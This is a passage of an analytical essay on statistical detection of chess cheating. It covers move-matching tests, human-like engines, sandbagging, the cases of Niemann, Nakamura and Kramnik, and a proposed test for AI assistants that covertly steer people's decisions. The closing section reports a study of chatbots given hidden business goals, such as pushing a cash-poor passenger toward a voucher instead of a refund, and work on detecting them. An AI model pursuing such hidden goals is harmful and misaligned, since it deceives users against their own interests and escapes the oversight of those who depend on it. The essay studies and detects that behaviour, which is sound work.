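Suppose two players, E and F, face the same ten positions. The model gives each player a 90% chance of matching the engine in five easy positions and a 10% chance in five hard ones, so the expected number of matches is five. E matches in all the easy positions and none of the hard ones, while F does the reverse. Both have five matches and a z-score of zero, although F's pattern is about 3.5 billion times less likely than E's for an honest player. The Move-Matching test compares only the total number of matches with the expected total, so it loses the information about which positions they came from.

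Turk and Polson's alternative keeps some of that information. They plot a game as a path, with position difficulty on one axis and move quality on the other. In their model of honest play, quality falls as difficulty rises, so the path runs back and forth without circling consistently in either direction. If good moves tend to follow difficult positions, the path circles in one direction and encloses an area. Their measure is this area, counted as positive for one direction and negative for the other.

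The area is also a weighted sum of move quality, where quality is the centipawn loss with a minus sign:

weight = (difficulty of the previous position − difficulty of the next one) / 2

Here are two more invented players, G and H, in five positions. A missing neighbour at either end counts as zero.

| Position | Difficulty | Weight | G's loss | H's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 10 | 20 |
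| 2 | 1 | −2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

G and H each lose 100 centipawns in total, with the same five losses in a different order. G's area is 0 and H's is 60, mostly because H plays badly just before the hard position and well just after it.

Turk and Polson simulated games meant to resemble Magnus Carlsen's, then reassigned the same moves to different positions. The average loss, match rate and z-score did not change, so a test using those totals could do no better than chance. The order-sensitive test rated the rearranged game more suspicious than an honest one 75% of the time. Across 40 games, it detected 61% of the simulated cheats, and it flagged one of 300 honest matches.

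The order-sensitive test has the opposite weakness. It barely responds to a little help on every move, because such help raises the totals without changing the timing. Turk and Polson therefore recommend a combined detector. The table shows how often each test rated an assisted game more suspicious than an honest one; random guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of help | Totals only | Order only | Combined |
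|---|---|---|---|
| A little on every move | 100% | 59% | 99% |
| Same totals, different timing | 49% | 95% | 94% |

### Testing the simulation

These results are too good to expect in real chess. The simulation scored 100% for a little help on every move, but by Regan's match rates, a 2100 player who played like a 2800 would have a higher match count over 40 moves than an honest 2100 player only about 84% of the time. The simulated totals also include move quality, but a perfect score from single games still suggests that the simulated players vary too little.

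Other numbers look odd too. The imitation Carlsen matches the engine on 47% of moves, whereas Regan gives 61% for a player rated 2800. An imitation grandmaster rated about 145 points lower matches slightly more often, on 49%. The order-sensitive test scores 75% against rearranged games in one experiment and 95% in another, and Turk and Polson don't explain the difference.

The assumed delay is a bigger problem. In the simulation, a cheat's accuracy rises one move after the position becomes difficult, and the order-sensitive measure is designed to detect this lag. But a player who asks an engine about a difficult position gets a move for that position, not the next one. In the table above, position 3 has a weight of zero, so G's area would still be 0 even if G had found the engine's best move there instead of losing 40 centipawns. The measure might still work if difficult positions come in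 clusters or if help arrives late, but someone would have to show this with real games.

Real players also cannot freely rearrange the quality of their moves. A position with one legal move allows no error, and in another position every reasonable move may be within 5 centipawns of the best. Changing one move also changes every position that follows. Turk and Polson's proof about totals is correct, but a real cheat's totals would rarely stay exactly the same, so the existing tests probably have a little more power against selective help than they do in the simulation.

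The likelihood ratio and the Brier score can also use the positions without assuming a delay. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. For matches with the engine, E's Brier score is 0.01 and F's is 0.81, so this test separates two players with the same z-score. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, lists a test of this kind and says it has so far been no stronger or weaker than his original one. This suggests that a cleverer formula may not make selective help easier to detect, although Regan's cases may have included few cheats of this sort.

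As a better trial, Turk and Polson themselves propose taking real games from a public database, adding engine moves to some of them, and checking which ones the detector finds.

### Weaker and more human-like engines

Keren's helper played at full strength. A cheat might instead use an engine that plays at a lower level or imitates people. Lowering an ordinary engine's strength doesn't make it play much like a person. In the tests that introduced Maia, an engine designed to imitate people, no version of Stockfish or the neural-network engine Leela predicted people's moves more than 46% of the time at any rating level. Every Maia network did at least that well at every rating level.

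*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia shares most of the human biases the study tested. For example, it plays more captures and checks than Leela and castles more often. But it moves pieces backwards at least as often as Leela, and people tend to overlook such moves. An investigator might be able to use such differences from human play, though they would probably show only over many games. Allie imitates thinking times as well as moves, so timing may not help much either.

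Whether this disguise works depends on the test. Regan's z-score can detect an improvement even when the moves look human, but it can't show the cause. A 1400-rated player who copied every move from a 1700-strength adviser would get about the same z-score as the underrated junior.

A likelihood ratio that compares a human model with Stockfish could mislead the analyst. Moves from a human-like adviser will usually fit the human model better, so they will count as evidence of honest play. Adding a human-like engine to the comparison helps only if its moves differ from those of a higher-rated human player.

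There seems to be no published detection rate for this kind of help, even from 2025 or 2026. A weak adviser limits how much a player can gain, because someone who always copies its moves can't play much better than it does. The more it helps, the further the player rises above their expected level.

### Sandbagging and false ratings

Some players disguise their strength without computer help. In sandbagging, a player deliberately plays below their ability to lower their rating, usually to face weaker opponents in a later event. FIDE counts this as cheating. According to Chess.com's help page *What is a Sandbagger?*, the wider offence of rating manipulation also includes choosing the wrong skill level for a new account.

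Sandbagging lowers a player's rating, which makes the unaided baseline too low. When the player starts trying again, the z-score rises as it does for the junior, and a hearing panel could wrongly convict the player of using an engine instead of sandbagging. If the player does use an engine, deliberately bad games in the same sample can bring the average back down.

In Regan's slides, a "skill profile" can replace the official rating. An investigator could build one from earlier games that the player had good reason to win, and compare it with the suspicious losses. But a profile based on only a few games would be very imprecise.

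Successful cheating, by contrast, inflates the player's rating. If one well-placed assisted move a game adds 140 points, the official rating will eventually rise to reflect the help. By Regan's match rates, a player rated 140 points higher should match the engine's choice about 2 percentage points more often. One assisted move in 25 raises the match rate by at most 4 percentage points, so about half or more of the excess disappears once the rating catches up.

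There is little evidence on how common sandbagging is. Schu and Haller surveyed 1,924 German club players for their 2025 paper, *Cheating and Doping in Chess*. When asked directly, 6.0% of those who played online and 1.4% of those who played in person admitted deliberately losing a game in the previous 12 months. The researchers didn't ask why, so some players may have been helping a friend. Outlook India's *Sandbagging In Chess Explained* reports that FIDE's disciplinary actions over sandbagging rose by 27% between 2022 and 2024, but stricter enforcement could explain such a rise.

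### What an unflagged record is worth

The formula for the odds after a flag has a counterpart for players whom the test doesn't flag:

odds after no flag = odds before × (1 − detection power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose 1 in 50 players cheats, and a test with Turk and Polson's detection power and almost no false alarms does not flag a player after 40 games. If cheats take help on twelve moves a game, the chance that this player cheats falls to about 1 in 230. If they take help on eight, it falls only to 1 in 59, and at five or fewer it stays close to 1 in 50. A clean record is therefore good evidence against heavy engine use but almost no evidence against light use. Turk and Polson warn that presenting the lack of a flag from their own test as evidence of innocence is a serious misuse.

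The number of undetected cheats could be large. Schu and Haller estimate that 7.1% of German club players used an engine or another forbidden source of information in an in-person game within a year, with a 95% range of 4.3% to 9.8%. To protect respondents, they asked each person to think of a relative's birthday, and the date determined whether that person answered a harmless question or the one about cheating. The researchers saw only a yes or no, then subtracted the number of yeses expected from the harmless question.

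This is far above Regan's estimate of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. The survey figure includes anyone who cheated even once in a year, even by taking a tip from a friend. Careless answers also matter when the true figure is small. If 5% of respondents ticked a box at random, they alone would add about 2.5 percentage points. When asked directly, only 0.5% of in-person players (ten people) admitted following a game with an engine, and a few of them may have misread the question. Regan's estimate could still easily be too low, because it draws partly on experience with a test that misses light help.

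Grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said on a podcast that he knew of a cheat whom Regan's test had missed. When the statistics fall short, FIDE's rules let officials use other evidence, such as video or the opinions of grandmasters, to conclude that someone cheated online. Smerdon's survey gives little reason to trust opinions about single games. People with more than ten years' experience judged 58% of the games correctly, and Caruana got three out of seven right. In the tournament, players were no more suspicious of opponents who had received more engine moves, but they made more accusations when they had blundered more themselves. Video and searches for devices are more promising against selective help, because a hidden phone is no harder to spot when the player rarely uses it.

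## Contested cases in chess

In some well-known chess cases, officials had a phone, text messages or a confession as well as the statistics, but in others they had little besides the moves. Several of the most famous suspects have never been found guilty of cheating in person, or of cheating at all.

### Phones, messages and a confession

In the case of grandmaster Igors Rausis, statistics led officials towards physical evidence. His rating climbed from about 2500 to nearly 2700 in his fifties, when most players decline. Yuri Garrett, then secretary of FIDE's Fair Play Commission, said the commission had been following a player for months thanks to Regan's statistics. In July 2019, at a tournament in Strasbourg, someone photographed Rausis with a phone in a toilet cubicle, and he admitted using it during a game. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title. His confession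 covered only one game, so nobody knows how much of his earlier rise was his own work.

The case against Sébastien Feller began when a French federation official saw text messages on the phone of Cyril Marzolo, who had followed the 2010 Olympiad from France with an engine. According to the federation, Marzolo texted moves to the team captain, Arnaud Hauchard, who passed them to Feller by standing behind particular tables. Regan's analysis supported the accusation, but officials could hardly have worked out each man's role without the messages. Feller denied cheating. The federation and FIDE suspended all three men.

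In October 2024 the organisers of the Spanish team championship expelled Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster who plays for Romania, after a phone turned up in a toilet at the venue. He had played only two games. Suppose those games had 50 counted moves and he would normally match the engine on 60% of them. To score above FIDE's in-person threshold of 5.00, he would have needed 48 matches. The move test could therefore have caught him only if he had copied almost every move, but the phone was evidence even if he rarely used it. FIDE's ethics commission later upheld a three-year ban and stripped him of the grandmaster title, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*.

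### Findings without a device

In December 2012, Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated a little over 2200, scored six points from nine games at a strong tournament in Zadar, Croatia, and beat several grandmasters. Officials searched him and found nothing. On Regan's test, his moves were far outside the range expected at that rating. Ivanov lost when the organisers switched off the live broadcast for one round, which would have cut off any helper watching online, but this is weak evidence because his opponent was much stronger. At a later event, he refused to let officials inspect his shoes and forfeited.

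The Bulgarian federation eventually banned Ivanov, who denied cheating, and nobody ever produced a device. The statistical case against him is still much stronger than one against an improving junior, because he was performing hundreds of points above a long-established adult rating. An out-of-date rating can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Anyone who doubted the accusation could also check the games with an engine.

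In 2020, Wesley So publicly accused Tigran L. Petrosian, an Armenian grandmaster who shares his name with a former world champion, of cheating. Petrosian's team had beaten So's in the final of the PRO Chess League, an online competition run by Chess.com. Chess.com decided that Petrosian had broken its fair-play rules in the semi-final and the final, gave the title to So's team, and banned him from the site for life. Petrosian angrily denied the charge. Chess.com did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could only decide whether to trust the company. Its decision did not bind FIDE, and Petrosian continued to play in person.

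### Hans Niemann

On 4 September 2022, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Three weeks later he said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had publicly admitted.

Niemann had admitted using an engine online at ages 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. In October 2022 Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money and some as late as August 2020. The company relied on his moves and on behavioural data such as window changes. A FIDE panel that used Regan's analysis later agreed that Niemann had cheated online more than he admitted, but its estimate was well below Chess.com's.

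Chess.com called Niemann's rise statistically extraordinary, but said it had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Regan tested his in-person games from the previous two years and found them normal. Niemann was improving quickly, which should have raised his z-scores, so ordinary scores are good evidence against heavy engine use but very weak evidence against a hint or two per game. Carlsen's supporters could therefore still suspect Niemann, but the statistics didn't support their suspicion.

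A widely shared video by the player and trainer Yosha Iglesias showed several of Niemann's games scoring 100% on Let's Check, the ChessBase tool described earlier, which pools the analyses that users upload from many engines. When many people suspect a game, more users upload analyses of it from more engines, so suspicion alone can raise its score.

If a player agrees with one engine on 60% of moves, and each further engine matches a fifth of the remaining moves, ten more engines raise the score from 60% to 96%. ChessBase warned in its manual that a high score isn't a sign of cheating and that only low scores are informative, because they help to clear a player.

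Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Nakamura and others in October 2022 for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful boycott. A federal judge dismissed the boycott claim in June 2023 and declined to take up the defamation claims, so no court examined whether the accusations were true. The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann back onto the site and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

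In December 2023 FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

### Nakamura's 45.5 points from 46 games

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, drew attention to a run on Chess.com in which the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 blitz games, with three minutes per player for each game. Kramnik based this accusation on Nakamura's results rather than his moves. His table put Nakamura's performance over the run at 3627, against a rating of about 3300.

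A performance rating is very sensitive to single results when the score is nearly perfect. For Nakamura's 45.5 points out of 46 against opponents averaging 2933, the Elo formula gives a performance of about 3717. One more draw would have lowered it by more than 120 points, to about 3594. If he had won all 46 games, the formula would have given an infinite rating.

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, asked instead how likely it was, given the run, that Nakamura had played honestly. They objected that Kramnik treated the probability that an honest player would have such a run as the probability that Nakamura was honest, which is the prosecutor's fallacy described earlier.

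Their calculation begins with the rating gap of 366 points, which they turn into the odds of winning one game:

10^(366/400) ≈ 8.23, so the probability of a win is 8.23 / 9.23 = 0.8916

They count the draw as a failure to win. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

An honest Nakamura would therefore produce such a result in about one set of 46 games in 35. For the prior they take a remark by Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, that about 1 online player in 10,000 cheats. They also assume that a cheat would be certain to produce the run. The odds that Nakamura was honest fall from 10,000 to 1 to 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of 99.65%. (The abstract gives 99.6%. The closing discussion gives 99.9%, which doesn't match the calculation.)

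Almost all of that confidence comes from Anand's remark. With a prior of 1 in 500, Maharaj and colleagues get 93.5%. Regan estimates a far higher rate for online chess, 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, though his estimate for in-person play is close to Anand's figure. A famous player with a career to lose may well be less likely to cheat than the average online player, but nobody has measured by how much.

The assumption about cheats, by contrast, is too harsh on Nakamura. Under the same model, a cheat is most likely to score exactly 45 wins in 46 games if their chance of winning each game is 45/46, and even then the probability is only 37%. The run is therefore at most 13 times more probable for a cheat than for an honest player, rather than 35 times. The last column of the table includes this correction.

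| Share of players who cheat | Probability of honesty if a cheat always produces the run | Probability of honesty with the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.65% | 99.87% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 88% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% | 79% |

Draws also complicate the calculation. The Elo formula predicts a score in which a draw counts as half a point, so 0.8916 is slightly higher than the probability of a win. If 6% of the games would normally be draws, the probability of a win is about 0.86, and the probability of 45 wins falls from 2.9% to 0.8%. Maharaj and colleagues argue that other features of blitz, such as wins on time and opponents who play worse after a loss, make long runs more likely than their model predicts. Ratings alone aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

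### Where the 46 games came from

Nakamura himself replied that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues call this reply a mistake too. They cite the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under each explanation, and not on why someone stopped collecting data.

Nakamura was right, though. The principle applies to all the data, and it doesn't allow an accuser to leave out more than 3,400 games that a cheat would presumably have been winning as well. Someone who knows only that these were the most striking 46 games should ask how often an honest player's record contains such a stretch. If we divide 3,500 games into 76 separate blocks of 46, and Nakamura has the same advantage over his opponents in all of them, the chance that at least one block has exactly 45 wins is

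1 − (1 − 0.0286)^76 ≈ 0.89

With the 0.8% figure that allows for draws, the chance is about 45%. Both numbers are too low because a run can start at any game, not only at the beginning of a block. An honest player would probably produce such a run eventually, so it does little to distinguish that player from a cheat, and the choice of prior hardly matters.

Chess.com said it had generated nearly 2,000 fair-play reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. FIDE's Fair Play Commission also asked outside experts, who agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal play. Their conclusions appear in FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, the July 2026 decision in a disciplinary case against Kramnik, Nakamura's accuser. Smerdon applied what the commission describes as Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks normal too.

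Kramnik calls Smerdon's research flawed or fabricated and says the commission misrepresented his method. He insists he looks for "overperforming streaks" (presumably runs that beat what the ratings predict), not winning streaks. No official body has found that Nakamura cheated.

### Navara, Naroditsky and the case against Kramnik

Kramnik later published statistics about many other players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament. In May 2024 he posted a list of twelve leading players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". The later case centered on two grandmasters, David Navara, from the Czech Republic, and Daniel Naroditsky, an American known for his teaching videos and livestreams.

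Kramnik denies having accused Navara of cheating. He says that Navara misunderstood a post, and that he then clarified it publicly and in a letter. Kramnik also claimed that an engine had been running on Naroditsky's second monitor, and asked how it could have followed the game automatically. According to Kramnik, Naroditsky had admitted running an engine during a "speedrun", a series of games in which a strong player climbs through the ratings on a new account. Naroditsky denied cheating, and the Fair Play Commission reported that Regan had found no evidence of it in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Neither Naroditsky nor Navara has had a finding against him.

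FIDE's Management Board filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, and the Fair Play Commission filed another a month later. A three-member chamber of the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission heard them together and decided them on 3 July 2026. On eleven charges it reached these results:

| Result | Charges |
|---|---|
| Guilty, unanimously | Bullying; failing to act as a role model |
| Guilty, by two votes to one | Disrespect for others' dignity; harassment; psychological abuse; unjustified accusations; reckless accusations of cheating; failure to cooperate |
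| Not guilty, by two votes to one | Breach of integrity and honesty; breach of responsibility and accountability; causing reputational harm |

The chamber banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years. It suspended the second year for a three-year probation period and also ordered twelve months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but the chamber held that the rules don't allow a ban and a fine for the same breach.

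### What the chamber decided about the method

The Fair Play Commission's experts objected to Kramnik's use of accuracy figures and performance ratings as evidence of misconduct. But he had not published his full method, so they worked from fragments of it. He also refused to answer the investigators' questions, saying they had no jurisdiction. The chamber concluded that it couldn't definitively call the method unreliable while parts of it were undisclosed, and gave him the benefit of the doubt. FIDE said in its summary that the proceedings were not meant to determine whether the method was scientifically valid.

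The majority nevertheless relied on the method's weakness when it convicted Kramnik of reckless and unjustified accusations. It noted that nobody had validated the method and that qualified experts had substantially criticised it. This is mostly compatible with declining to treat the report as conclusive. An unvalidated method may still be right, but a person who publicly casts suspicion on somebody needs better grounds than a method that might work. However, the majority also cited "methodological shortcomings identified by the evidence", and that evidence came largely from the same report. Kramnik has a fair point to raise about this on appeal.

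Khaled Arfa, who chaired the chamber, dissented on five of the eight guilty findings. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and compared the case with FIDE's 2023 ruling on whether Carlsen's withdrawal from the St Louis tournament amounted to one. He also thought Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion, since other elite players had complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday.

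The majority's answer to the first argument is more convincing. It asked what a reasonable reader would take the posts to mean, and a list of names under the words "Cheating Tuesdays" is hard to read as neutral data. On the second argument, the majority held that general concern about online cheating can't justify suspicion of a particular person. This agrees with the statistics, because a high base rate raises the odds equally for everyone in the pool and doesn't help identify who cheated.

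All three members, including Arfa, convicted Kramnik of bullying because he kept posting after the first wave of criticism and added sarcasm and accusations of lying. They thought a reasonable person would have seen that the dispute could escalate and would have stopped or changed approach. They also pointed out that nobody who runs an established detection system, including Regan, uses it to publish data about named individuals. They accepted that Kramnik was trying to fight cheating, and the two who acquitted him on the integrity charge praised him for offering to work with FIDE.

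Kramnik called the decision an "unlawful verdict" and told the Associated Press that he would appeal, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026). He alleges repeated procedural violations, the Russian journalist Алешин reported in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). The Court of Arbitration for Sport set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). No ruling was public by 5 December.

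Kramnik has also turned to the civil courts. ChessBase's *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE* noted that it was unusual for him to choose a civil court over the sports court. РИА Новости reports that a claim he announced in September 2026 is for about $675,000. A separate defamation suit in Geneva names Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom.

### Harm to the accused

Navara told FIDE that the affair had caused panic attacks, trouble sleeping and concentrating, and, in June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. His rapid chess rating fell by 68 points. Kramnik denies responsibility and says Navara publicly blamed FIDE for his distress. The chamber found enough evidence that at least one player had suffered significant mental distress, though it didn't need this finding to convict.

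Naroditsky's friends said he lost weight from stress and became obsessed with proving his innocence. In his last livestream, he said that since the accusations, whenever he started doing well, "people assume the worst of intentions". He died in October 2025, aged 29. According to ABC News, a toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death but didn't claim that Kramnik's posts caused it. Kramnik says people have cynically linked him to it without any factual basis.

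An accusation based on a winning streak is very hard to answer because it gives the player nothing specific to dispute. Rausis's accusers had a photograph, and an innocent player in his place could have disputed what it showed. A player's games after a public accusation are also poor evidence of guilt or innocence, because an accuser can attribute good results to continued cheating and bad results to having stopped. The rating points Navara lost could have come from the distress he described, but a determined accuser could present the loss as confirmation of cheating.

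### Statistics alone, secret methods and public accusation

The Rausis case became famous because a statistical flag led to the discovery of a phone, but it doesn't prove that such flags can be trusted. Outsiders don't know how many other players FIDE has watched for months without finding anything, so they can't work out from the well-known cases how often a flag is right. They could do that only if FIDE published the outcome of every full test above some score, including the cases it dropped. FIDE could publish these outcomes without naming anyone.

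Statistics can establish cheating with little other evidence when a player exceeds expectations by as much as Ivanov did and other people can repeat the analysis. More supporting evidence is needed when the player is merely better than expected, or when an accuser has chosen the games. Regan's test did not flag Niemann's in-person games, and four years later the most we can conclude is that nobody has shown he cheated in them.

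In both the Petrosian and Kramnik cases, secrecy kept the accused players from checking the evidence against them. Chess.com has a much better reason for secrecy than Kramnik does, because cheats would study a published detector. A blind trial would solve much of this problem without revealing any formula. An independent examiner could add engine moves to some real games, as Turk and Polson suggest for their own detector, then remove the names and ask the owner of the method to pick out the assisted games. The examiner would then publish the share of honest players flagged and the share of cheats caught. Kramnik told the chamber that he was willing to submit his statistics for independent review, so such a trial could have tested his claims before he posted anyone's name.

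Confidential reporting also has a drawback, because an institution can ignore the reports it receives. Kramnik says that FIDE and Chess.com ignored his requests, and the two chamber members who acquitted him on the integrity charge agreed that his offer to cooperate with FIDE led to nothing. A complaints system would be harder to bypass if it had to give accusers a reasoned answer by a fixed date. An accuser who disagreed could then ask for a second expert without publicly naming the player.

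## Rebuilding the test for decisions outside chess

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test for covert steering based on the chess method. Oxera expects exams and job applications to face similar problems but offers no test for them. Turk and Polson suggest using their measure on exams and trading desks but have not tried this. Published methods from other fields supply most of the parts for a steering test, but nobody has tried the combined test on steered people, so any figures for its performance are calculated rather than measured.

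Existing work on hidden AI goals mostly examines what the AI wrote. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies company chatbots whose operators have given them a private business goal. In one example, an airline passenger with very little money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The study's detectors use only the conversation, and training them on several styles of instruction raised their score for tracing covert goals from 53% to 84%, where guessing would score 50%. This approach requires a saved conversation, but employers usually have a record only of the choices people made.

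### Replacing the four requirements

The chess test needs a standard for comparison, a baseline of unaided performance, many comparable decisions, and a rule for turning a score into a finding. The table lists a possible replacement for each in three kinds of work.

| Requirement | Hiring shortlists | Loan approvals | Medical triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | The candidate the assistant ranked higher | The assistant's advice to approve or refuse | The urgency level the assistant suggested |
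| Unaided baseline | Other recruiters' choices from the same CVs, without the assistant | Officers' decisions on similar applications before the bank had the assistant | Nurses' own urgency levels, recorded before they see the suggestion |
| Comparable decisions | Few per recruiter | More, but lending conditions change | Many, though a lot of cases are obvious |
| What a flag leads to | A second shortlist made without the assistant | Fresh decisions on a sample by another officer | A clinical review of the assistant |

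The standard for judging decisions changes the most. No program gives every job candidate a value that all sides accept, and outcomes can't replace it. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that a sensible decision can still look wrong afterwards, because outcomes depend partly on chance. But a test for steering needs a record of the option the AI favoured in each case, not a measure of decision quality. The assistant's logs could supply that record.

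Old records are the easiest source of a baseline. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used 110,080 reviews from before 2023 to set a threshold that only 0.1% of them exceeded. The threshold also flagged 0.1% of 14,271 human reviews from a 2023 conference. But choices are harder to compare across years than writing. A loan officer's approval rate in 2022 depended on that year's interest rates and applicants, so it may not predict well what the same officer would do unaided today.

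A fresh baseline requires people to decide some cases without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when someone's first decision already matches the AI's advice, their final decision can't show whether they relied on it. If the first decision differs and the person then switches to the AI's advice, the influence is visible. But if a recruiter starts by reading the AI's summaries, the summaries may already have influenced their first decision, so it can't serve as a baseline. Another recruiter would have to judge the original CVs without the summaries.

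Chess also supplies far more data than most workplaces. Regan contrasts its many players, real competition and clear goals with decision-making studies, which often have fewer than 100 subjects in simulated conditions. A single decision gives very little evidence of AI influence. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people faced seven decisions, and at least some people chose each option in every decision. When 647 raters saw pairs of decisions, one made by an AI, they picked out the AI's more often than random guessing would in only one of the games.

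FIDE expects a player with a high enough score to rebut the presumption of cheating. A nurse steered by an AI assistant has done nothing wrong and doesn't know what there is to rebut, so it makes more sense for a flag to trigger an inquiry into the assistant. Since that inquiry threatens nobody's career, an employer could also use a much lower threshold than FIDE's.

### The favoured option instead of the best one

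*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to the test needed here, although it deals with students who copy homework answers from an AI. Braun and colleagues point out that a well-prepared student can answer every question correctly, so correct answers don't prove copying. They therefore alter the pictures in multiple-choice questions so subtly that people should still see the same question, but an AI assistant tends to choose a particular wrong answer, known in advance. A student who copies the assistant throughout will repeat those mistakes.

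For a 20-question assignment, Braun and colleagues calculate that their test would flag at least 95% of such students and fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones. The calculation depends on five researchers' estimates of how often honest students would choose each wrong answer.

The same reasoning applies to covert steering. Suppose a triage assistant suggests the right urgency level for most patients but rates patients with one insurer as less urgent than they are. A nurse who agrees with it about other patients may simply be competent. Agreement about that insurer's patients is stronger evidence of the assistant's influence, because a competent nurse would often have disagreed.

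Braun and colleagues have an advantage over someone investigating steering, because they choose the favoured option themselves and can pick one that few people would choose. In a workplace, whoever built or configured the assistant determines what it favours, and that option may already be popular.

### A model of steering

Let p be the probability that a person would choose the favoured option unaided. Suppose the person follows the AI on a share L of decisions and chooses as before on the rest. Agreement is certain when the person follows the AI and has probability p otherwise, so the overall probability is

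L + (1 − L)p = p + L(1 − p)

Some of the decisions in L would have matched the AI's choice anyway, so the share of choices that the AI changes is only L(1 − p).

*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) uses almost the same model for exam cheating. In this model, the answers one student copies from another always match, and the rest match as often as they would have without copying.

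To compare steering with no steering, an analyst multiplies together one likelihood ratio for each decision:

- if the person agrees with the AI: (p + L(1 − p)) / p
- if the person disagrees: 1 − L

The second ratio is simple because a steered person can disagree only on decisions where they don't follow the AI. With L = 0.10, the ratios are as follows.

| Unaided probability of the favoured option | Ratio for agreement | Ratio for disagreement |
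|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

When a person agrees with the AI on an option they would rarely choose alone, the odds that the AI steered them nearly double, but agreement on an obvious choice barely changes those odds.

The z-score works as it does for engine matches in chess, with p in place of the probability of matching the engine.

Romero and colleagues prove that, among tests that use only the total number of matches, flagging people with a high total is the most powerful way to detect copying, provided the probabilities are right. The likelihood ratio also takes account of which decisions matched, so it can do better when p varies from case to case. If p is constant, the total already contains all the useful information.

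An analyst who doesn't know L can average the likelihood ratio over several values, such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30.

### How many decisions the test needs

If a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two acceptable candidates and, without steering, would pick the AI's preferred candidate half the time, an L of 0.10 raises agreement from 50% to 55%. Over 400 decisions, the expected number of agreements rises from 200 to 220. The standard deviation is 10, so the expected z-score is 2. About 1 in 44 unsteered recruiters would score at least that high by chance. At 220 agreements, the likelihood ratio for L = 0.10 against no steering is 7.4.

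The z-score grows with the square root of the number of decisions. To reach an expected z-score of 5, FIDE's threshold for in-person chess, the recruiter has to make 2,500 decisions and agree on about 1,375. In general,

decisions needed = (z / L)² × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5 the last fraction is 1, which gives these figures:

| Share of decisions on which the person follows the AI | Agreement | Decisions for an expected z of 3 | Decisions for an expected z of 5 | Decisions for 90% detection power at a threshold of 5 |
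|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 3,600 | 10,000 | 15,800 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 900 | 2,500 | 3,900 |
| 0.30 | 65% | 100 | 280 | 430 |

If steered people have an expected z-score of 5, a threshold of 5 will catch only about half of them, because their scores vary around that average. The last column shows how much more data it takes to catch nine in ten.

Halving L quadruples the number of decisions needed. That number depends just as much on how often the recruiter would choose the favoured option unaided. If the recruiter would choose it 90% of the time, an L of 0.10 changes only 1% of choices, and reaching an expected z-score of 5 takes 22,500 decisions. If the recruiter would choose it only 10% of the time, 280 decisions are enough. Braun and colleagues need only 20 questions because their copying students almost always follow the AI, and few honest students would give the same answers.

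People in some jobs could make 2,500 decisions fairly quickly. A triage nurse who sees 20 borderline patients a shift would need 125 shifts. But a loan officer with ten borderline applications a week would need about five years, and a recruiter who makes 100 close choices a year would need 25. Over 25 years, the employer would probably replace the AI assistant several times.

If the AI can't change the obvious decisions, only the close ones help detect its influence. Suppose a bank's 2,500 decisions include 1,000 clear approvals, 1,000 clear refusals and 500 borderline applications. The assistant favours approval and has an L of 0.10 on the borderline ones, which adds 25 approvals. Treating all 2,500 decisions as coin flips gives a z-score of 1, while estimating p separately for each application gives 2.2 because the clear cases no longer add any random variation. Regan's model benefits in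 the same way when it treats forced chess moves as nearly certain.

### A baseline that is five points too low

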